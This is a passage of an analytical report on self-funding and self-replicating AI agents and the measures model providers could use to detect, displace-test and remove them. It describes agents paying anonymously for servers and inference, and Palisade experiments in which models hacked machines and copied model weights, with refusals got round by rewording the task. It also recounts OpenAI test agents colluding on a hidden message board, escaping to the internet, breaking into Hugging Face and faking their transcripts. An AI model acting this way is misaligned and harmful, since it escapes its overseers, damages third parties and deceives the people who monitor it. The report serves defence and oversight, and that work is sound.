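Some companies promote "know your agent" checks as a solution. These are meant to link an agent to a developer or owner, as KYC links an account to a customer. One open standard, ERC-8004, lets people register agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can read the entries. But according to Hodge, registration is voluntary, most participants don't declare an owner, and nobody verifies the declarations. Allen and colleagues raise the same problem with Agent Cards, the descriptions that agents publish so that other agents can find them. A wallet's signature on a registry entry shows that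 the same key is still in use, and an agent without an owner can provide that signature as easily as anyone.

Allen and colleagues also describe a way to vouch for an agent's code without publishing it. A language model inspects the code inside a sealed part of a processor and issues a report tied to that exact version. The report has limited value for a model provider because it would not identify the agent's owner, and two hundred copies of one agent would all have the same good report. An OpenClaw agent's aims are also in text files that can change after the inspection.

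A registry entry would be more useful if someone the provider already knows vouched for it. A company with a verified account could sign its agents' entries and agree to answer questions about those agents. The provider could then clear registered agents quickly, without treating unregistered ones as more suspicious than before.

### The agent that bought a server with bitcoin

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent used bitcoin to rent a server, set up and fund a "child" agent, and buy AI credits. Roland Bewick, a developer at the bitcoin wallet company Alby, had built the system. The agent rented the server from LNVPS, which doesn't check customers' identities, and bought the credits from PayPerQ, which sells access to AI models without requiring an account. It paid over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. Alby said it was the first agent to create a child agent and pay for its own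 infrastructure.

The demonstrated steps are real progress towards stage 3, where an agent pays for its own inference and hosting. The agent could spend money, and it found sellers who didn't ask for an owner. The missing part is income. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Bewick, describes what the agent bought but mentions no earnings. Bewick designed the project and could be held responsible for it. In the ordinary set-up, according to Alby's *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw*, the owner runs the wallet software, creates a connection for the agent and can give it a monthly budget. Alby makes that software, so it also has an interest in publicity.

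Bewick has reasons besides promotion. He thinks there will be "really big problems" if everything an agent does is tied to its owner's name. A user who lends an agent a credit card exposes their own credit to its mistakes, whereas a separate wallet with a small balance limits the damage. Agents also can't easily upload an ID or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Alby had already made the same choice for people in January 2025, when it closed a wallet service that handled over a million transactions a month rather than seek a licence that would have required identity checks.

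An agent can have its own wallet and still have an accountable owner. Alice could give BobClaw a wallet with $50 in it, keep the power to refill or empty it, and tell the model provider that the agent is hers. The sellers would learn nothing about her. The danger comes when nobody providing services to the agent knows who she is, and LNVPS and PayPerQ can operate this way.

### Automaton and Conway Cloud

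Conway Research designed *Automaton* to put all of stage 3 into one program, and advertises it as an agent that pays its own costs, copies itself and improves its own code with no human operator. On its first run, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to get an API key from Conway Cloud, a service that accepts stablecoins for servers, domain names and access to models. As its balance falls, the agent moves to a cheaper model and works less often, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can set up a copy of itself, put money in the copy's wallet and write the copy's first instructions.

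People have more of a role than the advertising suggests. Someone has to install the program, choose the agent's name, write its first instructions and enter an address for its creator. The software also includes a command for the creator to send the agent money. Sigil Wen, who started the project, paid for much of the early activity himself. In TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he described loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, seeing them used up within minutes and running his personal credit cards to their limits. He also claimed that thousands of agents were running but was vague about which made money, saying that successful agents wouldn't reveal their methods.

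The evidence therefore shows that many agents used resources someone else had bought, but not that any of them broke even. Wen expects most agents to fail and a few to do very well. If he is right, the average agent's results would be a poor measure of the risk, and a useful test would record each agent's earnings and gifts separately.

Wen argues that it is safer to develop such agents in public, where others can watch, than in private. The program gives creators the right to inspect every change. Its three fixed rules forbid the agent to harm or deceive anyone and require it to accept being shut down for lack of money rather than break the rule against harm. Each copy inherits the rules, but because the code is open, anyone can remove them before starting their own agent. The open code does help model providers study the design.

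Conway Cloud matters to model providers mainly because it resells access to their models. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 among its models and advertises that customers need no human account. An identity check by Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore cover only the holder of the account Conway Cloud uses, not the agents that buy access through it.

### "Unstoppable" agents

The survey by Allen and colleagues comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of researchers from several universities. They use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Marino and Juels (2025) had already argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency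 and Smart Contracts* that agents with cryptocurrency create new ways for AI to cause harm. Juels also co-edited the survey.

The survey treats this as a risk to study and doesn't claim that such agents exist. It also disputes that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous, according to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*. A wallet lets an agent hold money, but the agent still needs a model and a machine to run on. A separate IC3 paper surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence that most AI-agent crypto platforms let agents trade on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. People may therefore be making the decisions in many projects marketed as autonomous agents.

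To limit damage, Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps built into the blockchain, limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending suddenly changes. They point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after the harm has happened, and that payments on a blockchain are final. Caps and circuit breakers should work well when an owner wants to restrain an agent and keeps control of the settings, so they can keep a stage 2 agent within its owner's budget. They would do little against an agent that already has its own money and sole control of its wallet, because it can move the money to a new wallet without a cap.

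### Following $100 to a model call

Suppose an agent earns $100 for a piece of work and spends it on inference and hosting, enough for about three days in the earlier example. The opportunities to ask who owns the agent depend on how the money moves.

| Step | By card | By self-custodied wallet with USDC |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays for the work | A marketplace or payment company needs a named person to pay | Only the customer can ask who controls the address |
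| The agent holds the money | The bank knows the account holder and can freeze the account | No company holds the wallet, but Circle can freeze the tokens |
| The agent buys inference | The card's issuer and the card network can refuse the charge | A reseller can ask for an owner before it accepts the tokens |
| The provider receives payment | The provider can ask the cardholder for ID | The provider can ask the reseller who its customer is |
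| The model answers | The provider can suspend the cardholder's account | The provider can suspend the reseller, or one customer if the reseller identifies them |

When an agent pays by card, several companies have a named person on file before it spends any money. That person may have only lent their name, but they can lose their bank account, so they have a reason to care what the agent does. If the card is stolen, its owner will probably notice the charges.

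On the wallet route, perhaps nobody asks who is paying until the money reaches the reseller. If the agent first converts its tokens to dollars at an exchange, it needs a verified person there, and the payment then follows the card route. If it uses bitcoin, Circle is not involved. If it buys access to an open-weight model from a host that takes cryptocurrency, the model's developer is not involved either, and the host may be the only company that could ask who is paying.

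A human helper can take the agent's stablecoins and pay its bill by card, so the helper looks like an ordinary customer to the provider. Monitoring may still reveal that no one on the account ever writes to the agent, and the pause test would then show whether the helper can stop it.

### What the provider can decide

A provider can require ID from customers who spend more than a set amount. If unverified accounts are limited to $10 a day, the example agent, which spends $30 a day on inference, would need three accounts, or two if it used a model at half the price. The provider can add up the spending of accounts that load the same identity files and ask for ID once the total passes $10. Most hobbyists would never have to show ID. An agent could stay below the threshold by working less, but it would then earn less while still paying for its server.

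How a customer pays matters less than whether the provider has verified who they are. A verified customer who pays in stablecoins is easier to hold responsible than an unverified one who pays with a virtual card. However, a bank or card network can stop a card payment, so a provider might accept cryptocurrency only from verified customers. Banning cryptocurrency completely would hurt people without access to cards and push others towards resellers.

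Resellers need the most attention because they can undo every other check. The provider can require them to identify customers who spend more than the same threshold and to pass on a stable ID for each. To test whether a reseller complies, the provider can buy access from it anonymously and send a distinctive phrase. If the request gets through, the phrase will appear in the traffic of whichever account the reseller uses, which the provider can then limit or close. Honest resellers would have more paperwork and lose some customers who value privacy.

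The test works only for the provider's own models. Conway Cloud also lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so it could stop selling Claude and GPT and keep its customers. The agents would then have to earn enough to cover their costs using a different model. An identity check can't show whether they could, because that depends on the model's ability and price.

Others control the rest of the agent's spending. Circle decides when to freeze tokens, and it has little reason to act against an agent that has broken no law. Banks and card networks decide which agents may use a card, sellers decide whether to accept payment from an unknown wallet, and lawmakers decide who is liable when an agent has no owner. A provider can report a suspicious wallet to these organisations. It can also use its terms to make account holders responsible for every agent on their accounts, though this binds only its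 own account holders.

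## Testing whether a measure stops escalation or moves it elsewhere

A provider that closes the accounts of 600 agents can't tell from its own records how many of them bought inference from another company the next day. To find out whether the measure worked, the provider has to monitor the places the agents could go, starting before it closes the accounts.

### A test in four steps

The same procedure works for any measure:

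1. Name the resource that the measure removes. A memory limit removes stored text, and a suspension removes a supply of inference.
2. Find the nearest substitute, which is whatever the agent or the persona's user could switch to with the least trouble.
3. Estimate what the substitute costs and how well a copy works with it.
4. Measure activity in both places, before the measure starts and after it has run for a while.

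A suspended agent may switch to a rival company's model. It can often also return to the same provider, through a reseller or under a borrowed name, and use the same model as before.

The last step is the hardest, because providers can't read one another's traffic. They could exchange hashes of the identity files they have blocked and count how many turn up at other providers. A provider can also search for public posts in which people name the model that now runs their persona, or follow a known wallet on a blockchain to see which seller receives its next payment. These methods all miss some cases, so they tend to understate displacement.

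The result combines three numbers:

net reduction = blocked share × (1 − displaced share × relative performance)

The blocked share is the part of the original activity that the measure stops on the provider's service. The displaced share is the part of that blocked activity that continues elsewhere. Relative performance is how well a displaced copy performs compared with before the block, where 1 means it performs as well as before and 0 means it achieves nothing.

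Suppose 1,000 ownerless agents use a provider's models and each finishes two paid jobs a day. The provider suspends accounts, and a month later 400 of the agents remain, so the blocked share is 60 per cent. Other companies had 300 such agents before the suspensions and now have 590. Their numbers had been growing by about 50 a month anyway, which leaves 240 that probably moved, or 40 per cent of the 600. Each of these now finishes one job a day instead of two, so relative performance is 0.5:

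0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48

The provider sees a 60 per cent drop in the agents' work, but the measure has cut it by only 48 per cent overall. If the other companies recognised only half of the agents that moved, the true displaced share is 80 per cent and the net reduction is 36 per cent.

Relative performance can also be above 1, because an agent whose old model refused part of its work may get more done with a model that refuses less. If every blocked agent moved and then did 20 per cent more, total activity would rise by 12 per cent.

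For a persona, developers can compare how many new copies each displaced copy causes. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, the awakened persona carried over less faithfully to Llama than to GPT-4o. This suggests that each displaced copy causes fewer than one new copy on average, though a less faithful persona may still get people to post its text.

Activity can also continue without any agent moving. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expects self-copying agents to fill every niche that can support them, up to its capacity. If the 600 agents earned their money from one kind of gig work, other agents can take that work once they are gone. The commenter also saw some good in clumsy early agents, because they would use up easy money that a more capable successor could otherwise use to grow. eggsyntax replied that there are probably more benign ways to remove that money. The provider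 should check both where the old agents went and who is doing their work now.

### The earlier budget with a cheaper model

The example agent reads 5 million tokens a day and writes half a million, which costs $30 on Claude Opus 5.5. The French company Mistral lists Mistral Large 4 at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, so the same use costs $6.80 for input and $2.09 for output, about $8.90 in all. With $1 for the server, the agent needs $9.90 a day instead of $31, about 68 per cent less.

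An agent that was just breaking even on Claude will still cover its costs after being blocked unless its earnings fall by more than 68 per cent.

The agent in the section on monitoring earned $35 a day and had $4 left over. If it finishes half as many jobs on the cheaper model, it earns $17.50 and has about $7.60 left, so the block has nearly doubled its surplus. The surplus falls below $4 only if earnings drop by more than 60 per cent, and the agent loses money only if they drop by more than 72 per cent.

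If all 1,000 agents in the worked case were like this one, the provider would get a very different result depending on what it counted:

| What the provider counts | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on its own service | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| The same agents anywhere | 1,000 | 640 | 36% |
| Jobs they finish per day | 2,000 | 1,040 | 48% |
| Money they have left per day | $4,000 | $3,430 | 14% |

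The last row matters most for self-support, because agents can spend the surplus on copies.

Cheap inference also lets an agent profit from jobs it usually fails. In the earlier example, the agent finished a $20 job one time in ten and lost an average of $1 per attempt. At Mistral's prices, an attempt costs about 89 cents instead of $3, so the agent makes money even if it succeeds only one time in 22. With no income, it could also run on $300 for a month instead of ten days.

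These figures assume that the agent uses as many tokens as before. A weaker model may need more attempts at the same job, and if the agent used twice as many tokens, it would cost about $18.80 a day. A 39 per cent fall in earnings would then be enough to make an agent that had just broken even lose money.

If an agent managed its money well and a cheaper model left it better off, it would already have switched from Claude, so a block could only hurt it. Many agents probably don't manage money that well, because their owners choose a model on the first day and never compare prices. Automaton, however, switches to a cheaper model by itself when its balance falls. Blocking an expensive model would do little harm to such an agent when it is short of money.

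Prices can't settle this, so the provider has to run the same agent on the same sample of paid jobs with each model and record what the agent earns, how many tokens it uses and how often a person has to step in.

### How close open-weight models have come

Mistral can refuse a customer just as Anthropic can. An open-weight model is a more durable substitute because many hosts can sell access to it and nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

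Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, quoted in Willison (2026), compared several models on 100 tasks that involved taking control of a program through a flaw in it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, fully succeeded in 4 per cent of trials, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Anthropic had documented Mythos Preview by early May 2026, and the GLM-5.3 result appeared at the end of September, so an open-weight model came close to a leading closed one on these tasks in roughly half a year.

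That is one narrow skill, and both success rates are low. If each task had a single trial, the comparison would be four successes against six, which is too few to tell the models apart. The ability to break into programs may also be a poor predictor of whether a model can keep a customer happy for a month. But the broader trend is in the same direction. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the capability gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably by December 2025, while AISI saw less progress in protecting open-weight models against misuse.

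### Copying a model onto another machine

Stage 4 requires an agent to install a model on another machine. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this several times, but each time they made some part of the job easy.

Around the end of 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked two open-weight models to make running copies of themselves. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90 per cent, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical essay on the work. The essay identifies gaps in the statistics and notes that each copy went onto a separate filesystem. In a 2025 follow-up, Pan and colleagues reported 70 per cent success with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, again with direct access to where the copy would run. These tests show that models well below the best of their time could already install a model,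 but they do not cover how an agent would get a machine to run it on.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by the research group Palisade, also required the agent to break into the machine it copied itself to. Each run had two isolated machines. The agent started on one and had to find a security flaw in a web application on the other, extract login details, and copy over a model's weights, the software to run it, the agent framework and its own instructions. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

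| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
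| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores measure how well they could set up a different model, not whether Claude or GPT could escape from its developer.

The second column treats refusals as failures, which is the better measure for ordinary versions of these models. By that measure, the small Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5.4. But refusals were a weak barrier. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time in one stage of the experiment, never in the next and 78 per cent in the last. The researchers could often avoid a refusal by describing the task differently, and anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

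Breaking in was often easier than copying. When Qwen3.5-122B didn't refuse, it gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Runs that failed during copying usually ran out of context or time, so a better framework might raise the copying rate with the same model.

The Palisade researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a server in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. Because this was a single successful chain, it does not provide a success rate. In separate runs where the copies had to launch the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in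 2 of 32.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each application had one simple flaw and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection, and its login details were stored where an attacker could reach them. The prompt named the target, and every target had a graphics processor large enough for the model. Few servers on the internet have such a processor, and the researchers think finding suitable, vulnerable machines would probably be the main bottleneck in practice.

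For the reproduction number to exceed one at a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy has to find an average of more than three suitable machines before someone shuts it down. The researchers supplied these machines in the test, but a copy on the open internet might find none.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expect the copying to stand out on a monitored company network, since the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. The Palisade researchers answer that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, that the agents copied the files in several ways, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a median of 10 days before companies notice an intrusion. The danger would be greater on a server whose traffic nobody monitors.

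Palisade's hardware prices also show what an agent would pay to run its own model on an honestly rented machine. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre processor at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The example agent would pay Mistral only $8.90, so a lone agent has little financial reason to host its own model. A group could afford it more easily, since five copies sharing the processor would each pay $4.80 to $9.60 a day.

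### Small models on household devices

A model that ran on cheap consumer devices would have far more machines to choose from. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

The researchers tested three things separately. In the first test, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. In the second, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B, a larger model, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

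In the third test, the researchers had an agent try to spread from one device to the next across eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, which made it too big for the devices, and it ran on a separate server throughout. None of the other open-weight models tested, including those small enough to fit on the devices, could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, even though they could query a larger model for help.

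The researchers had also made breaking in unnecessary by letting each device accept commands over the network without a password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they therefore call their results an upper bound and add, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton tried a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls his house. He gave it a list of three devices, and it reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A model that makes such mistakes would struggle with a long installation.

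Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. They project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's general capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection uses a broad index of capability, so a small model with the same score might not be as reliable at this particular sequence. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027 (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*).

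Even a capable small model would be slow on this hardware. Fifteen boxes together generate 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day, while the example agent generates half a million. It would need more than 220 boxes to generate that many, without counting the 5 million tokens it has to read. At this speed, setting up one new host would take Gemma4-26B between 71 and 150 hours, and Qwen3.5-9B between 28 and 51.

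Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work even at the fastest of these rates. But the copies would work at the same time, so the spread could be much faster. Going from one infected device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about two months if each doubling takes three days. This would require a steady supply of vulnerable devices whose owners didn't notice the infection.

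Such a fleet would earn little. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes one idea from the study, in which a worm sells the output of its stolen machines on a freelancing site. At Mistral's output price, a day's writing from 15 boxes is worth about 14 cents. Two million boxes would bring in less than $19,000 a day, and few customers would wait for text at that speed. But the worm would pay nothing for electricity or hardware, so almost any income would cover its costs. The need to break even therefore limits the worm much less at stage 4 than at stage 3, and the supply of vulnerable machines matters more.

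Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, doubts that "self-replicating" is the right term for a model split across several devices. He told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that earlier malware already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each new kind. He thinks a model that did this work would save attackers money but give them no new capabilities. Cheaper attacks are still a problem for a model provider, because none of this activity would pass through its accounts.

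### Whether a few companies can still refuse

eggsyntax's view that a few companies could stop most long-running agents by acting together depended on open-weight models being poor at long tasks. By late 2026 that advantage has clearly shrunk. The OpenClaw user who replied to eggsyntax's essay thought a useful agent needed a model like Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 now outperforms that model on Anthropic's test of taking over programs, and GLM-5.2 can direct a simplified replication from start to finish. The ARTEX attackers already relied mostly on cheap Chinese models. Provider controls don't reach the adaptive worm described earlier at all, because it uses no commercial model.

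None of this shows that an open-weight model can support itself. Palisade's chain lasted under three hours, ARTEX had human operators, and Anthropic's tests didn't involve earning money. eggsyntax's argument was about long unattended work, and it may still hold for ordinary paid work of that kind. A provider can check by running the best open-weight models through the week-long test described earlier.

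The argument also applies, in a different form, to companies that host models. GLM-5.2 is too large for a household computer, so to use a model of that class, an agent must rent or steal data-centre hardware, or buy inference from a company that has it. These hosts can refuse customers even though the developer no longer can. There are more hosts than leading developers, and they compete mainly on price, so an agreement among them would be harder to reach. It would also be fragile, because if nine out of ten hosts joined, most agents could move to the tenth, and the displaced share might barely change.

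Before any of these problems arise, a developer can still choose not to publish a model's weights. The Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts about worms that use AI for *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled if the capability became widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. Even so, a developer has a good reason to run replication tests before publication, while it can still withhold the weights in response to the results.

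### Applying the test to the five measures

| Measure | What it removes | Nearest substitute | Cost and quality of the substitute | What to count, here and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limits | Stored text that restarts a persona | A saved spore pasted into a new chat | Free; works about as well for a user who keeps it up to date | Personas that return unprompted; pasted and imported persona text |
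| Detecting text that asks to be copied | A route from one reader to the next | Reworded text, a link or another chatbot | A few minutes' work; rewording may weaken the text | Blocked texts; working copies from the same seeds on other services |
| Retraining or retiring a model | A model that readily plays the persona | Another company's model | Often free; the persona may come out weaker | New persona cases on each model; public posts that name the new one |
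| Monitoring API traffic | An account that supplies inference | A cheaper model, a reseller or a stolen key | About $8.90 a day or less; weaker work only if the model changes | Suspended agents; the same identity files at other providers and hosts |
| Identity and payment checks | An anonymous way to buy inference | A borrowed name or a reseller that doesn't ask | About $3.30 a day for a rented account; the same model | Abandoned sign-ups; traffic from resellers and newly verified accounts |

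The last two columns are starting points, and a provider would have to fill in its own numbers. But the table already shows that different parts of the formula determine the result for different measures.

An agent that passes an identity check under a borrowed name keeps its old model, so its relative performance is close to 1. Identity checks therefore work only if few agents find a person willing to help or a careless reseller. When a chatbot is retrained, nearly every determined user can find another one, so the displaced share among these users may be high. For them, retraining helps only if the persona works less well on the new chatbot.

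With memory limits, the displaced share should be close to 0 among users who never set out to keep a persona, but it may be close to 1 among those who treat the persona as a friend. The average would reveal little about either group, so a provider should measure them separately, for example by checking whether an account has ever pasted or imported persona text.

API monitoring has the widest range of outcomes. Relative performance stays at 1 if a suspended agent finds a stolen key for the same model, and falls towards 0 if the only model it can find is too weak to complete its jobs.

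A second measure can also block the alternative that agents turn to when the first one stops them, so the two are worth testing together. In the worked case, suspending accounts cut the agents' work by 48 per cent. If a new rule for resellers then stopped half of the 240 agents that had moved, the displaced share would fall to 20 per cent. The net reduction in work would rise by only 6 points, to 54 per cent, because the displaced agents were doing half their old work. The same rule would raise the reduction in the agents' surplus from 14 to 37 per cent, because the displaced agents had the most money left over.

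## Removing copies that are already running

Suspending an agent's account stops its inference but leaves its files on the server and its money in the wallet. If it has a key to another company's model, it can be working again within minutes. Removing a copy for good requires deleting its files, closing its accounts and freezing its funds at about the same time, which no single company can do alone.

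A provider that finds running copies could proceed in six steps:

1. Confirm that the copies exist and find out whether anyone controls them. The provider can use the account grouping and the pause test described earlier. An owner who can stop the agents should do it.
2. Preserve evidence. The provider saves requests, commands and billing records, and asks each host to copy the server's disk before deleting anything.
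3. Map what the copies depend on, including accounts, servers, wallets, stolen keys and any place where they leave files for one another.
4. Agree on a time with the other companies involved.
5. Act together at that time.
6. Watch for a return for at least a year, using hashes of the identity files and the known wallet addresses.

If the copies are stealing money or breaking into machines, the provider should immediately stop providing inference to them and take the remaining steps afterwards.

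### Who can do what

The legal details in this table are for the United States.

| Party | What it can do | Legal basis | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Suspend accounts, keep records, warn other companies | Its terms of service | Delete files on someone else's server |
| Cloud host | Copy a disk, shut down a server and delete it | Its contract with the customer | Give the contents to police without a legal order, apart from exceptions such as a danger to life |
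| Bank or card company | Freeze an account, refuse charges, report suspicious activity | Its contract with the account holder and money-laundering law | Reach coins in a self-custodied wallet |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its tokens at an address | Its terms, sanctions and court orders | Freeze bitcoin or another issuer's tokens |
| Police | Seize servers and funds, compel companies to produce records, make arrests | Warrants and court orders | Act abroad without the help of local authorities |

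US police can also require a host to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they apply for a court order, which helps with the second step.

*Personality Self-Replicators* also mentions stopping agents by exploiting a security flaw in the framework they run on. A company that did this on a stranger's machine would probably break computer crime law, even if it only deleted the agent. It would need the owner's consent or the help of police with a warrant. The framework's developers can publish an update that disables certain agents, but an agent that controls its own server doesn't have to install it.

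### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were not spreading personas or self-funding agents, since they ran on OpenAI's machines at its expense. But the incident is unusually well documented and shows how slow the first step can be, even for a company that owns the agents, the machines and the logs.

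OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

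The dates up to the end of July come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first note for other agents in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
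| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the package store and restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another security alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
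| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved, then stops all training and inference for the main one |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |

METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face dates it to 9 July. METR and Hugging Face may count different events as the start, because agents were already breaking into a program at another hosting company on 9 July and found Hugging Face login tokens on 10 July.

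The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models that OpenAI planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The attack was one reason, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

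OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four days from Hugging Face's public disclosure, to recognise the agents as its own. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing their findings, so exchanging server names on 17 July might have saved three days.

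The earlier signs didn't reach the people in charge of the response on 5 July, who didn't know about the board or understand what the agents were using it for. The tests also ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI tried that review on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. A provider dealing with self-copying agents needs to make the same decisions in advance, because copies can multiply while staff work out who is in charge.

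### What the incident adds to the procedure

Evidence from the agents may be false. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to run one command while their transcript showed another, and METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators should check an agent's own record against logs from the host and the network, which the agent is less likely to have been able to change.

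The map also has to include the accounts of people who have done nothing wrong. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept stolen credentials and attack code in an account belonging to a customer of another company. They relayed traffic through a second customer's program at Modal, a cloud company. A host that deleted everything on the map would destroy these customers' work, so it should contact them first or remove only the agents' files.

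Responders should plan a takedown using separate accounts and machines that the agents have never reached, because the agents may be able to read plans discussed on a compromised system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents involved read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and obtained tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system.

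An agent can come back even when no earlier copy is running. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it wiped the message board. Within about two days, agents had made a new one by writing messages in folder names instead of files. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to stop the copies, replace every key the copies could have read, and delete the notes they left.

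### Agreeing on a time

A provider that acts alone may alert the remaining copies and cause them to move, but waiting for hosts and other providers gives the copies time to multiply. Suppose there are 200 copies and their number grows 2.5-fold each week, as in the earlier monitoring example. The provider can stop 60 per cent by itself. If it does so today, the remaining 80 copies grow to about 118 in three days. If it waits three days to act jointly, there are about 296 copies, and stopping 95 per cent of them leaves about 15.

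Waiting is better in this example, as long as the copies do little damage in the meantime and the partners act on time. If the joint action also reached only 60 per cent, waiting three days would have gained nothing.

AI developers could coordinate the removal of running copies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out servers, so they could close accounts that an agent is using. But the agreement doesn't commit members to close accounts at an agreed time, and many companies that an agent could turn to are outside the group, including DeepSeek, small hosts and most resellers.

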